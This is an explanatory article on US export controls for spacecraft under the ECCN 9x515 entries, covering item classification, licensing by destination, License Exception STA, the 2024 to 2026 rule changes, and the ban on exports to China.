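Paragraph .x covers the parts, components, accessories and attachments that no other paragraph describes. It applies to parts for spacecraft on either the munitions list or the Commerce list. A plain mounting plate for a military imaging satellite is a Commerce item unless the munitions list covers it.

Whether a part belongs in .x depends on the meaning of "specially designed". Section 772.1 of the EAR defines the term by a two-step test, usually called catch and release, whereas in ordinary English it refers to what the designer had in mind.

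The catch covers any item whose development gave it the particular properties responsible for reaching a controlled level of performance. It also covers any part, component, accessory, attachment or software for use in or with a controlled item, which includes almost everything bolted to a satellite, however simple.

The release then lets out a part, component, accessory, attachment or piece of software if any of the following is true:

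- a formal government ruling has already placed it in EAR99 or in an entry that does not use the term "specially designed";
- it is a fastener or similar basic item, such as a screw, washer, spacer, spring or wire;
- it has the same function and performance, and the same or equivalent form and fit, as an item in production for a product that is uncontrolled or controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons;
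- its developer expected it to go into such lightly controlled or uncontrolled products, either alone or alongside controlled ones;
- its developer made it for general use, with no particular product or type of product in mind.

BIS described this definition as relatively objective. That is fair for the fasteners and for the comparison with parts already in production, because an engineer can check both against a drawing. But the last two releases depend on what the developer knew, which the exporter must prove with documents from the time of development. Two identical parts can therefore be classified differently if only one company kept its design records.

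#### Why BIS dropped "space-qualified"

The draft of .x instead covered "space-qualified" parts, meaning those designed, manufactured or successfully tested to work more than 100 km above the Earth. Six commenters asked what would happen to an off-the-shelf part that passed such a test. The test result alone could have moved an unmodified EAR99 part to 9A515.x.

Testing also made a poor dividing line. Under the definition, a test qualifies only the unit tested, not the rest of the production run. Two commenters pointed out that radiation testing destroys the unit, so manufacturers test a few samples and fly others from the same batch. The units that reached orbit might therefore not have counted as space-qualified, even though the destroyed samples would have.

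BIS replaced "space-qualified" in .x with "specially designed", so a successful test could no longer change a part's classification there. BIS could not fix the definition of "space-qualified" itself because the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their controls on arms and dual-use goods, had agreed on the wording in 2012. The term therefore remains in several other Commerce entries, mainly for electronics and sensors, and .x excludes the parts those entries cover.

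#### The least sensitive parts

Two commenters asked for a paragraph with light controls for basic components. BIS agreed and created paragraph .y. Parts listed there are controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons, though the ban on exports to China still applies. The paragraph was empty at first, and a part could be added only after a company applied and Commerce, State and Defense agreed that the part did not need the controls of .x.

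The first addition came in July 2015 and covered discrete electronic components outside .e. The 2017 rule added five more types of part, all of them space grade or for use in spacecraft:

- thermistors, which are resistors that measure temperature;
- ceramic filters for microwave signals;
- Hall effect sensors, which detect magnetic fields;
- certain small plugs and connectors, with their cables;
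- flight cable assemblies.

In more than two and a half years, the paragraph had gained six types of part. These parts are so ordinary that listing them shows how much .x covers by default. Each release started with an application, so a company with a simple part had to decide whether easier exports were worth the effort of applying. Once BIS published its decision, the company's competitors benefited too.

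### Test equipment and software

ECCN 9B515 covers equipment specially designed to produce, develop or test complete spacecraft and the parts named in Category XV(e). It does not cover equipment for the unnamed parts in 9A515.x. For example, a simulator that checks a satellite's encryption unit is outside 9B515 even when the unit itself is in 9A515.x.

The entry also covers chambers that reproduce the vacuum of space at pressures below 10⁻⁴ torr, less than a millionth of atmospheric pressure. A commenter warned that ordinary commercial chambers might soon reach that pressure. BIS kept the threshold but limited the paragraph to chambers "specially designed" for spacecraft. The same "specially designed" limit keeps commercial chips out of 9A515.d.

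ECCN 9D515 groups most satellite software together but lists sensitive source code in a separate paragraph, such as the algorithms that control a satellite's attitude or build its navigation signals. BIS explained that software completely common to munitions-list and Commerce-controlled satellites is not "directly related" to the munition, so the ITAR does not cover it.

### Know-how and telemetry

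ECCN 9E515 controls the technology required to develop, produce, install, repair, overhaul or refurbish a spacecraft and most other items in 9A515. The word "required" limits the entry to information that matters for the controlled item. Separate paragraphs cover technology for sensitive source code, hardened circuits and, since 2017, the more capable remote sensing and servicing spacecraft.

The draft controlled more know-how, and ten commenters objected. The EAR define the "use" of an item as six activities: operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The draft controlled know-how for any one of them, so an operating manual alone might have needed a license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defended the general approach because the ITAR had controlled such information and the bureau wanted no break in coverage. After consulting other agencies, though,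 BIS removed operation and maintenance from the main paragraph, along with all know-how for ground stations.

BIS said only that it had found those controls unnecessary. Commenters had pointed out that the ITAR already exempted basic information on operating an item. Without the change, a satellite operator's manuals could have been controlled more strictly under Commerce than under State.

Raising a new satellite to its final orbit, keeping it there and moving it later are standard operations, so 9E515 does not control the know-how for them. If a solar panel fails to open and the maker's engineers go beyond the established procedures to find out why, their advice is repair technology, which the entry controls. The distinction makes sense because engineers who diagnose an unexpected fault often have to explain how the satellite works and why it was designed that way.

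Telemetry is the data that pass between a satellite and the ground. Several commenters asked whether each transmission might count as an export of technology. BIS and State said their policy was already that neither set of controls covers data limited to a spacecraft's health, status, measurements or raw sensor output, and they wrote this into their rules. Examples include temperatures, battery charge, orbital position and the images a payload takes. Converting the data into readable form or encrypting them does not bring them under control.

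An operator can learn from such data what the satellite is doing, but very little about how to build another. The exclusion does not cover source code, the commands that control a spacecraft, or classified technical data. BIS first applied it only to 9E515. *Clarifications and Corrections to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*, a November 2014 BIS rule in the Federal Register, extended it to the other aerospace technology entries because know-how for the International Space Station falls under them.

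One commenter proposed controlling only hardware, such as finished amateur radio satellites, and leaving the related technology uncontrolled. BIS rejected this, arguing that technology can matter more than the product made from it, because a country taught to design and produce satellites can make its own instead of returning to a seller for each one.

The radiation-hardened circuits in 9A515.e are controlled less strictly than most satellite hardware, but the know-how for producing them has the same strict reasons for control as the rest of 9E515. In 2014, BIS also excluded that know-how from the license exception for close allies, citing the sensitivity of radiation hardening. In 2017, it allowed companies to request eligibility case by case.

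### Four items classified

The examples below use the entries as the 2015 and 2017 rules left them.

The first example is a commercial communications satellite with no classified parts. The exporter starts with Category XV(a), which does not cover the satellite because it does not take images, collect signals intelligence, service other spacecraft or avoid collisions autonomously, and nothing else in that paragraph describes it. The satellite is also not one of the two projects in 9A004. It has none of the capabilities in 9A515.a.1 to .a.4, so it is classified under 9A515.a.5.

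The second item is a circuit rated at 300,000 rads that a company developed for that satellite. The exporter must first check the munitions list, because Category XI keeps certain custom chips for munitions-list articles under the ITAR whatever their radiation rating. If the circuit isn't covered there, the exporter turns to 9A515. The circuit fails the first test in .d, but it belongs in .e.1 if it passes the single-particle test. If it fails that test, the exporter skips .x, which excludes circuits, and checks the rest of the Commerce list.

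A circuit for the same satellite rated at 600,000 rads, but with a neutron rating too low for .d, belongs in 9A515.e.2, and classifying it there requires no latch-up test. Between June 2014 and July 2015, neither .d nor .e would have covered it.

The last item is an aluminum bracket that holds an antenna to the satellite's frame. Neither the munitions list nor any specific paragraph of 9A515 names it. The definition of "specially designed" catches it because it is a part for use in a controlled spacecraft. A bracket is not one of the basic fasteners that the definition releases, and no other release applies if the company designed it only for this satellite. It is then a 9A515.x item, even though it contains no secret and any machine shop could make it.

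Suppose instead that the company already sells the same bracket for an uncontrolled broadcasting tower and has changed its shape only to fit the satellite's bolt holes. The EAR still treat the form as equivalent if it was changed solely for fit. If function and performance are also the same, the release applies and the bracket is no longer classified under .x.

### Errors and formal rulings

Exporters make some errors by reading the entries in the wrong order, missing a munitions-list description or claiming a release without the records to support it. The agencies make others. Besides the gap for circuits, BIS forgot to include a paragraph for space suits when State took them off the munitions list. BIS added that paragraph, .f, in the November 2014 corrections, which took effect on the same day as the main satellite rule, so this gap never had an effect.

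The same corrections fixed a note listing the kinds of spacecraft in paragraph .a. The phrase "not identified in USML Category XV(a)" was in the middle of the note and seemed to qualify only remote sensing satellites. A hurried reader could have concluded that every commercial communications satellite was a Commerce item, even one with a capability on the munitions list. BIS moved the phrase to the end, where it applied to everything in the note.

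An exporter who is unsure whether the ITAR or the EAR cover an item can ask the State Department for a commodity jurisdiction determination. BIS can classify an item that is already under the EAR, but its classification does not settle which regulations cover the item. To release a part from "specially designed", or to move it to .y, an exporter needs a classification that State and Defense have also cleared.

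BIS offers advisory opinions when only the meaning of a phrase is in doubt. One commenter asked it to define when a circuit is "usable" for protecting missiles against nuclear effects, since extra missile controls depend on that. BIS conceded that the phrase could be hard to apply but declined to define it because the wording came from the Missile Technology Control Regime. It told exporters to request an advisory opinion on particular cases.

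A ruling that a part is not subject to the ITAR can still apply after the control lists change. State had issued such rulings for certain satellite parts before 2014, and their makers worried that the broad wording of 9A515.x would now cover them. BIS confirmed in the 2015 Federal Register notice that a general order already kept those parts out of 9A515, and it revised the exclusions in .x to make this clear. Such a ruling determines an item's classification but does not authorize any shipment.

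## Licensing by destination

After classifying an item, an exporter looks up the destination in the Commerce Country Chart. Each reason for control in the item's entry corresponds to a column in the chart. If the country's row has a mark in that column, the export needs a license. For both national security and regional stability, column 1 has a mark for almost every country, while column 2 leaves out most allies. An item's column therefore determines whether a customer in Germany or Japan can receive it without a license.

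In 2014 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assigned nearly all the hardware in 9A515 to column 1, so exporters needed a license for every destination except Canada. One commenter asked for column 2, and another asked BIS to take the unnamed parts in 9A515.x out of column 1. BIS agreed only for the less hardened circuits in 9A515.e, saying the government needed "visibility" into exports of parts made for spacecraft. Under column 2, companies could have shipped those parts to allies with no license and much less of a record. BIS preferred to require a license almost everywhere but let most exports to allies use an exception that creates a record.

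Exporters had to file an electronic customs report for every shipment of a 9x515 item, except the least sensitive parts in .y, regardless of value, even to Canada. They also had to print the item's ECCN on the invoice and the shipping document.

### Small shipments, spare parts and university satellites

Several license exceptions cover satellite hardware. One allows shipments worth less than $1,500, such as a bracket or a cable. Another lets a company replace a defective part or return an item a customer sent in for servicing. Because parts on most satellites cannot be replaced in orbit, this exception mainly helps ground stations and spacecraft that have not yet launched. Other exceptions cover temporary exports and shipments to US government agencies. Apart from some government uses, none of these exceptions applies to countries under a US arms embargo.

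The EAR normally bar most license exceptions for items controlled because of their use in missiles. Two commenters warned that this could subject some satellite items to stricter licensing under Commerce than under State. BIS responded by allowing certain exceptions for listed items that are part of a spacecraft or that a company ships in quantities suited to replacing parts. It said a statute prevented it from going further.

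Universities nearly lost an exemption in the transfer. The ITAR let them export satellites built for fundamental research, meaning research whose results they publish openly, and the draft Commerce rule had no equivalent. After a commenter noticed, BIS wrote one. An accredited American university can send such hardware to a university or government-backed research center in any country that is not under an arms embargo, if it meets these conditions:

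- everyone involved is a national of a country outside the embargoed group;
- the participants publish all the information about the hardware, including its design, and all the results;
- a permanently exported item goes into a research satellite, which must launch from a country outside the embargoed group.

This exception covers far more countries than the one for close allies. The safeguard is the university's promise to publish the design, since shipping the hardware then reveals little that would not become public anyway.

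### License Exception STA

The exception for close allies is called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). To use it, an exporter must:

1. Check that the item is eligible, because STA leaves out some satellite items.
2. Check that the destination is in Country Group A:5, a list that had 36 countries in 2014. STA also has a second group of countries for some other goods, but exporters cannot use it for any 9x515 item.
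3. Give the recipient information about the item.
4. Get a statement in which the recipient acknowledges the terms and commits to complying with the EAR.
5. Ship the item and file the same electronic report as for any other 9x515 export.

One statement can cover an unlimited number of products and need not expire. The exporter does not have to send it to the government for approval or wait for a decision on each order.

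The commitments in the statement continue after delivery. One commenter argued that a foreign company would no longer be bound by them once it had built the part into a larger product or found another exception that applied. BIS rejected this reading, saying that an export under STA is valid only if all the parties keep to its terms, including those in the statement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that paperwork takes 1 hour and 10 minutes for each STA transaction and 17 minutes for each license application. STA can still save exporters time because they can ship without waiting for a license and reuse a statement with a regular customer. A company that sells one part to one foreign buyer may gain little.

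No official reviews an STA order in advance, so the exporter has to notice a suspicious one. BIS added two warning signs to its guidance for exporters. One is an order for enough parts to service a hundred satellites when the customer's country is known to have two or none. The other is any indication that the customer may pass the item on to an embargoed country.

#### What STA leaves out

The 2014 rule excluded these satellite items:

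- spacecraft that service, supply or assemble other spacecraft, unless BIS approves the particular craft for STA;
- sensitive source code in 9D515.b, and software for hardened circuits in 9D515.d and .e;
- know-how for that source code in 9E515.b, and know-how for hardened circuits in 9E515.d and .e;
- anything in the 9x515 entries that is controlled for missile reasons.

An American company could therefore send a finished communications satellite to Germany under STA but needed a license to send the source code that controls the satellite's attitude. The distinction follows from BIS's view that teaching a country to build satellites can matter more than selling it one. Two commenters asked BIS to extend STA to all the software and technology. BIS refused on national security grounds, but it moved the know-how for developing and producing most satellites into 9E515.a, which is eligible for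 STA.

The exclusion for spacecraft has since grown. Under the version of 9A515 that BIS published in October 2024, exporters need BIS approval before they can use STA for the more capable imaging and radar satellites, suborbital craft or the remote sensing components in paragraph .g. They cannot use STA even for an approved satellite in this group if it contains certain removable propulsion systems controlled for missile reasons.

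### A satellite's two destinations

For most goods, the EAR treat the country where the item will end up as its destination. Transit through another country does not normally require a license, although the regulations list some countries where it does. A satellite counts as going both to the country that launches it and to the one that will control it.

A satellite poses different risks in the country that launches it and the country that controls it. The launching country has the satellite on its soil, and its engineers must work with the manufacturer to fit it to the rocket, while the controlling country can use it for years. The disclosures by Hughes and Loral in the 1990s arose from failed launches, so a rule based only on the customer would not have addressed the problem that led Congress to act.

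Some rockets launch from platforms at sea. In October 2024 BIS clarified that sending an item to a platform in international waters is an export to any country that owns or controls the platform, or has someone operate it on its behalf. More than one country can qualify, according to *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* (2024), the U.S. Department of Commerce's slides for a public briefing that November.

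### What a satellite application must contain

An exporter who applies for a license for a complete satellite has to arrange several things with other agencies first. If the destination is neither a member of NATO nor a country that the United States has designated a major non-NATO ally, the application must include:

- a plan, approved by the Defense Department, for controlling what technology the foreign parties can learn;
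- a plan for protecting encryption technology, approved by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's code-making and code-breaking agency;
- evidence that the exporter has arranged for the Defense Department to monitor the launch.

An applicant without approved plans can submit drafts that reflect discussions with the two agencies, and name the officials who know about them.

These requirements come from the 1999 defense act, which did not impose them on launches by NATO members and major allies. BIS chose to add a lighter version for those countries. The applicant submits either the same documents or a letter from the Defense Department stating that they are not required, so it must contact the department before applying in either case. BIS introduced the requirement without asking for public comment, saying it could not otherwise tell whether an exporter had complied with the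 law.

The documents required for a satellite can depend on the country of launch. A satellite for a British operator needs the full set if it will launch from India, which is neither in NATO nor a major non-NATO ally.

BIS's requirement applies only to license applications, so an exporter who can use STA for both destinations does not file these documents with BIS. State still controls American help with the launch, and the ITAR apply some launch controls to all satellites, including those on the Commerce list.

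### The paperwork compared with the ITAR's

The application became simpler for exports that still needed a license. State required a purchase order or contract with each application, so a company had to negotiate a sale before learning whether the government would allow it, while warning the customer that it might be forbidden. Commerce does not require either document, so a company can get an answer before spending money on a bid.

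Because no purchase order limits the application, a Commerce license can also cover all the exports a company expects to make to a particular customer while the license lasts, normally four years. One commenter wanted a single license for a whole satellite program, from contract talks to support in orbit. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that it could generally grant one if the applicant could define the items, users, uses and destinations.

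Commerce does not charge for license applications. In 2014 State's registration fees started at $2,250 a year and rose to $2,750 for companies needing up to ten licenses. State added $250 for each application beyond ten, up to a total of 3 percent of the value of the goods. To export know-how under the ITAR, a company had to draw up a formal agreement covering technical assistance or foreign manufacture. BIS expected its own applications to be less complex.

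Four commenters asked BIS not to attach conditions to technology licenses like the ones State had used. BIS would not promise this because conditions depend on the security risks of each transaction. A company with products on both lists could also have needed two licenses for one sale. To prevent this, the departments had created a way for State to license Commerce items that are used in or with munitions-list articles.

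### How the country tiers changed in 2024

BIS made the biggest changes to the 2014 arrangement a decade later, in three steps.

On April 19, 2024, BIS removed several license requirements for Australia and Britain, bringing their treatment closer to Canada's. All three countries belong, with the United States, to what American law calls the National Technology and Industrial Base. The April rule did not lift the license requirement for the more capable imaging, radar and servicing spacecraft, which BIS had taken off the Country Chart in 2017 and placed under a separate requirement that applies to every country, including Canada.

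A final rule of October 23, 2024 ended the separate license requirement for sending those spacecraft, and related components and know-how, to Australia, Canada and Britain. BIS had not denied any applications for these items to the three countries in the previous five years, and it expected to receive 90 fewer applications a year. The absence of denials is good evidence that the reviews were not stopping any sales, though the need to apply may have kept companies from attempting doubtful ones.

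The third step, an interim final rule of the same date, affected many more countries but mainly covered parts. BIS moved the unnamed parts in 9A515.x from column 1 to column 2, a change it had refused to make in 2014. The U.S. Department of Commerce briefing lists 40 countries to which solar arrays and similar parts could now go without a license, while ExecutiveGov's *BIS Updates Export Controls for Space-Related Products* gives "more than 40". The list includes nearly all of the European Union, as well as Japan, South Korea, India, Mexico, Argentina, South Africa and Turkey. BIS expected 400 fewer license applications a year.

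By then, BIS gave less weight to the visibility it had insisted on in 2014 and more to the low sensitivity of many parts and their importance to American industry. It reserved an empty paragraph, 9A515.w, for any part that turns out to need the stricter controls. The October rule also kept the requirement to file an electronic report of each shipment, so the government can still see where the parts go, though it no longer gets a commitment from the buyer.

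The same rule added 68 paragraphs to 9A515.y, the list of least sensitive parts, which had covered six types of part in 2017. NASA and BIS's technical advisory committees helped choose the additions. Parts on the list can go to almost any country without a license. Exports to China, Russia and Venezuela are among those that need one, except for some supplies to Russia for the International Space Station.

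BIS also waived the license requirement, regardless of country, for much of the satellite software and know-how shared in writing international technical standards. It reasoned that if American companies could not take part, foreign competitors would write the standards for servicing spacecraft in orbit. The waiver does not cover know-how for hardened circuits and remote sensing.

The table shows how the tiers work after these changes. Brazil represents countries that are friendly to the United States but are neither STA destinations nor on the list of 40.

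| Item | Australia, Canada, Britain | France | Brazil | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary communications satellite (9A515.a.5) | No license | License or STA | License | Refused |
| More capable imaging, radar or servicing craft (.a.1 to .a.4) | No license | License, or STA if BIS has approved the craft | License | Refused |
| Unnamed part made for a spacecraft (.x) | No license | No license | License, unless a small-shipment or similar exception applies | Refused |
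| Least sensitive part (.y) | No license | No license | No license | Refused |

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

BIS changed the Commerce tiers again on July 14, 2026, when it added the United Arab Emirates to Country Group A:5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* describes this as a significant easing. STA may now be available for some commercial satellites going to eligible buyers there, but other exports still need a license and the change does not affect items under the ITAR. Unlike most of the original 36 countries in the group, the Emirates are not a US treaty ally.

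Under the AUKUS security pact, a State Department final rule of December 30, 2025 exempts certain defense trade among the United States, Australia and Britain from ITAR licensing. Mannino and Perry (2026) note in *U.S. space export controls* that the exemption applies only to authorized users and excludes some technologies. They also note that Commerce's proposed exception for commercial space activities was not yet final in February 2026. It would cover space tourism, research and named NASA programs, such as the Orion spacecraft. Mannino and Perry question whether its final terms will be broad enough for everyday work like fitting and testing payloads.

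Canada was left out of the AUKUS exemption. It has a much older ITAR exemption, which the United States expanded in 2023, but Boucher, writing in SpaceQ on August 25, 2026, considers the AUKUS exemption deeper. The White House's August policy does not name the "allies and partners" that the coming update of export controls should help. Boucher concludes that the update could treat Canada the same as Australia and Britain, leave its current exemption unchanged or do something else.

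The uncertainty concerns the State Department's controls more than Commerce's. Canadian buyers already need no Commerce license for any of the satellites in the table. But rockets remain on State's munitions list, and Canada wants American rockets to launch from a spaceport in Nova Scotia. This requires a technology safeguards agreement, a treaty that sets terms for operating American launch technology abroad. The two governments announced in August 2024 that they had finished the main negotiations, but two years later SpaceQ found no public record of a signed agreement.

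### A British satellite launched from French Guiana

Suppose an American manufacturer sells an unclassified communications satellite to an operator in Britain that has booked a launch from the European spaceport in French Guiana. French Guiana is part of France, so the satellite's two destinations are France and Britain.

| Step | ITAR, before November 10, 2014 | Commerce rules of 2014 | Current rules |
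|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the satellite to French Guiana | State license | STA or Commerce license | STA or Commerce license |
| Giving the British operator control in orbit | State license | STA or Commerce license | No license |
| American help with joining the satellite to the rocket | State approval | State approval | State approval |

Under the ITAR, the manufacturer needed a license even though both destinations were NATO members. Their membership, however, exempted the launch from the monitoring that the 1999 act required elsewhere.

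The 2014 rules made the largest difference. France and Britain were both among the 36 STA countries and the satellite was not an excluded type, so the manufacturer could ship without a license after obtaining statements from its French and British recipients. If it applied for a license instead, it needed the technology and encryption plans and the monitoring arrangements, or a letter from the Pentagon excusing it.

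The 2024 reforms spare this exporter the British statement but little else. BIS relaxed the controls on complete satellites only for Australia, Canada and Britain, so the French launch still requires STA or a license. A French company that builds its own satellites benefits more, because it can now buy an American solar array without STA or a license.

Help with the launch needs State Department approval in all three periods. The AUKUS exemption does not change that, because France is not a member of the pact.

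If the operator chose to launch from Florida instead, Britain would be the only foreign destination, and the manufacturer would need no Commerce license or statement. The launch site matters more for a British imaging satellite with a 0.45 m telescope. It could also launch from Florida without a Commerce license, but sending it to French Guiana would require one unless BIS had approved the satellite for STA. By easing controls for three countries but not for France, BIS has given some allied customers a reason to prefer an American launch site.

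## The ban on exports to China and its reach over foreign-made satellites

For China, the main effect of the 2014 transfer was that the Commerce Department, instead of the State Department, now refuses export applications. Section 1261 of the 2013 defense act, which permitted the transfer, barred the transferred satellites and related items from going, directly or indirectly, to China, North Korea or any state sponsor of terrorism. It also barred anyone from launching them in those countries, or on rockets that those countries' governments or companies own, operate or build. An American satellite therefore cannot fly on a Chinese rocket, even if it launches from a ship or a third country.

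The President can waive the ban for a particular export after finding that the export is in the national interest and giving Congress 30 days' notice. SpaceNews wrote in December 2012 that no president had sought a waiver since the 1998 law that made all satellites munitions. Congress had earlier suspended satellite launches in China in February 1990, after the military crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests, but President George H. W. Bush waived that suspension for three American-built satellites over the next two years.

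China objected to sharing a list with North Korea and countries that Washington accuses of supporting terrorism, according to Space Daily, and urged the United States to soften the restrictions. Only Congress can remove China and North Korea, because the act names them. But a state sponsor of terrorism comes off the list when the State Department ends its designation. Cuba, for example, was on the list when the act passed but not on the one in a 2018 Department of Defense purchasing rule.

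### The rules for each group of countries

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implemented the act through license rules that are stricter for some countries than for others. The table shows the rules as BIS published them in 2014. The last two columns show how much controlled American content a foreign-made product can contain before it needs an American license.

| Destination | How BIS decides applications for 9x515 items | Content limit, most 9x515 parts | Content limit, .y parts |
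|---|---|---|---|
| China | Policy of denial | 0% | 0% |
| North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism | Policy of denial | 0% | 0% |
| Rest of Country Group D:5 | State's arms-embargo policy | 0% | 25% |
| Most other countries | Case by case | 25% | 25% |

A policy of denial is a published rule that officials will refuse applications of a given kind. BIS concluded that the 2013 act required such a policy for every 9x515 item going to China, North Korea or a state sponsor of terrorism. For countries under a comprehensive American arms embargo, the act requires only a presumption of denial, so an applicant can still argue for an exception.

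Country Group D:5 is the Commerce Department's copy of the State Department's list of countries under an arms embargo. One commenter complained that State described only about half of them as embargoed: ten under United Nations measures, and Burma, China and Sudan under American ones. BIS replied that its group matched State's list and that, on the same facts, Commerce would make the same decision about exporting a 9A515 item to one of these countries as State would about a Category XV item.

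BIS did not intend the move to Commerce to make any export to these countries easier or harder. The link also lets State affect Commerce licensing by changing its own rules.

The bar on most license exceptions for D:5 countries also applies to 9x515 items made in or shipped from one of them, even if the destination is an ally.

The ban covers even the least sensitive parts, those in 9A515.y. BIS added a sentence to section 744.21 of the EAR, which deals with military end uses in China. Whatever the buyer plans to do with the item, exporters now need a license to send anything classified under 9x515 there, including .y parts. Although the rule is written as a license requirement, BIS called it a prohibition when it answered comments.

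The act may reach further than the 9x515 entries, because it covers satellites and related items that moved to Commerce's authority "whether or not enumerated" on the Commerce list. When the gap in BIS's wording left some satellite circuits in EAR99, an exporter who checked only the Commerce list could have concluded that those circuits could be exported to China, even though the act may still have barred them.

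### Counting American parts in a foreign satellite

If a European manufacturer builds a $200 million satellite containing $2 million of American parts classified under 9A515, those parts make up 1 percent of its value. The usual de minimis limit is 25 percent, so the manufacturer can sell the satellite to a Brazilian operator and launch it from French Guiana without an American re-export license.

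If a Chinese operator buys the satellite instead, the limit is zero, so the manufacturer needs an American license, which BIS will refuse. BIS would also refuse a license if the Brazilian operator booked a Chinese launch, because the EAR treat the launching country as one of a satellite's two destinations. When a commenter asked about this situation, giving the example of a commercial satellite with one American component from 9A515.x, BIS answered that the zero limit applies both to the country of launch and to the country that controls the satellite afterwards.

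| Customer | Launch site | Limit on US content | Does the satellite need a US license? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | French Guiana | 25% | No |
| Brazil | China | 0% | Yes, and BIS refuses |
| China | French Guiana | 0% | Yes, and BIS refuses |
| Burma | French Guiana | 0% | Yes, and BIS follows State's embargo policy |

When the limit is zero, the value of the American parts makes no difference. If the satellite's only controlled American part were a $500 bracket, 0.00025 percent of the satellite's value, or a .y thermistor, the manufacturer still could not send the satellite to China. For Burma, the thermistor would count toward the ordinary 25 percent limit, because BIS applied the zero limit on .y parts only to China and Country Group E:1, its group for countries such as North Korea and the state sponsors of terrorism.

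One commenter asked BIS to apply the 25 percent limit to China as well. BIS replied that the 2013 act did not allow it, and that it would have kept the limit at zero anyway for national security and foreign policy reasons. The act's ban does not mention content limits, but its words "directly or indirectly" somewhat support BIS's reading, since a part inside a finished satellite reaches the buyer indirectly.

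A percentage limit requires a calculation, and companies get it wrong. In February 2026 Teledyne FLIR settled a case that included such errors, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Fines Teledyne FLIR $1 Million For Unlicensed China-Related Thermal Camera Exports* (2026). A zero limit avoids the calculation, but the satellite manufacturer has to trace every American part, including those its subcontractors bought, and find out whether each one belongs in a 9x515 entry.

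#### Satellites built from American know-how

A manufacturer that replaces every American part can still need an American license. Under the EAR's direct product rule, a foreign-made item comes under American control if it meets two conditions:

- its maker produced it directly from American technology or software in the 9x515 entries;
- the item itself fits a 9x515 entry.

A European company that builds solar arrays entirely in Europe from American 9E515 drawings therefore cannot send them to China without a license. The rule also covers items made in a factory if the factory or its major equipment is a product of such technology. Without the rule, a company could have avoided the zero limit by buying American designs instead of American parts.

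The rule for satellite items applies to re-exports to D:5 countries, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. BIS applied the equivalent rule for military items in the 600 series to several more country groups.

### The objection that military parts fared better

One commenter complained of inconsistency, pointing out that BIS generally treated 9x515 items more leniently than the 600 series, for example in its rules on License Exception STA, but more strictly for exports to China. Under the draft rule, BIS would review 600 series exports to China case by case but refuse satellite items, so on paper a part for a military truck had a better chance of approval than a bracket for a television satellite. Another commenter objected that many 9x515 items were purely commercial, with no military or intelligence use.

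The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) answered both by saying that the 2013 act required the policy of denial. This explains who made the choice, but not why a satellite bracket is more dangerous in Chinese hands than a truck part. BIS had argued elsewhere that any satellite gives its owner a platform with global reach. That is a stronger reason to withhold a finished satellite than to withhold a connector that a Chinese factory could make.

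The gap was also smaller in practice than in the text of the rules. BIS said it would review 600 series exports to D:5 countries, including China, under State's arms-embargo policy, which is to refuse arms exports to China. The difference the commenter found between the two rules was real, but it gave exporters no easy way to send military parts there.

### Help with launches and failed launches

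A European company could build a satellite with no American parts or know-how and launch it from China without breaking these rules. But if it hired an American engineer to help fit the satellite to the rocket, the engineer would need the State Department's approval. The State Department's 2014 rule in the Federal Register controls such help "regardless of the jurisdiction, ownership, or origin" of the satellite. The rule also covers help with planning, work at the launch site, and finding out why a launch failed.

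These services concern the rocket as much as the satellite. Engineers who fit a satellite to a rocket have to work out how the rocket will shake and accelerate its cargo, and those who investigate a failure may have to find the flaw in the rocket's design. Both kinds of knowledge can improve a missile. Launching an ordinary television satellite can therefore give a foreign rocket maker the chance to learn something that nobody would have licensed separately, which was the concern after the Chinese launch failures of the 1990s. Moving the satellite to the Commerce list does not reduce that risk, so State kept authority over these services.

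State had included these services in its draft general definition of a defense service. A commenter argued that a general definition should not contain clauses about particular programs, and State moved them into the munitions-list categories for rockets and spacecraft. It also clarified that the control applies only when an American helps a foreign person. In slides on the new rules, Wolf described the typical recipient as a foreign launch provider or the foreign company that integrates the satellite with the rocket.

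If a launch from a foreign country fails, Americans need a State license to take part in the investigation, and Defense Department officials must monitor all of the activities involved, whichever list the satellite is on. A launch counts as failed if the rocket lifts off but does not put the satellite into its proper orbit. If a Commerce-controlled satellite reaches that orbit and breaks down later, Commerce normally licenses help in diagnosing the fault.

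The State Department reserved the right to impose special launch controls even on the allied launches that the 1999 defense act exempts. The Pentagon's monitors are unlikely to be needed in China while the ban keeps American satellites off Chinese rockets. They are more likely to be needed in India, which is neither under the ban nor exempt as an ally.

The State Department's October 2024 proposal would ease some of these controls. Holland & Knight (2024) lists an exemption for certain services related to transmitting a rocket's telemetry. Another exemption, for American government space programs, would not cover launch vehicles.

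### Chinese students and engineers in the United States

Because of the deemed-export rule, the policy of denial can also apply when someone shows controlled satellite know-how to a Chinese citizen in Michigan.

Physics Today's *Good news for space research in massive defense package* describes the ban's effect on universities, where many graduate students in technical fields are Chinese. Thomas Zurbuchen, a professor of space science at the University of Michigan, said half the students in one of his classes were foreign and a third of those were Chinese. He welcomed the 2013 act but worried that its restrictions on China would affect some researchers.

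When a commenter asked BIS to do more for universities, BIS replied that classroom instruction is often not subject to the EAR. Laboratory work is more of a problem, because a student may need unpublished drawings to work on a real spacecraft. The exception for university research satellites excludes Chinese nationals.

### Enforcement

The 2013 act requires the Director of National Intelligence to report to Congress every two years on foreign attempts to acquire satellites and related items illegally. The report can include a classified annex. The act also requires the President to provide for end-use monitoring, which means checking what buyers do with exported items.

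Public penalties cover only the violations that officials detected and chose to pursue. One settlement over exports to China involved a 3D-printing company, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$2.78 Million Penalty for Illegal Aerospace and Military Exports*. BIS alleged 19 violations, including sending aerospace technology and metal alloy powder to China without a license. The company had emailed design drawings, some for military electronics and others for developing, producing, operating or repairing spacecraft. Besides the penalty, the company had to hire an outside consultant and complete two audits of its compliance program.

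The spacecraft drawings probably belonged in 9E515 and so fell under the ban. The company had also sent controlled technology to Germany without a license, but it could have applied for one with a fair chance of success, or perhaps used an exception. An application to send 9E515 drawings to China would have been refused. A manufacturer in this position therefore had no lawful way to send the drawings to a Chinese supplier, although it could easily email them.

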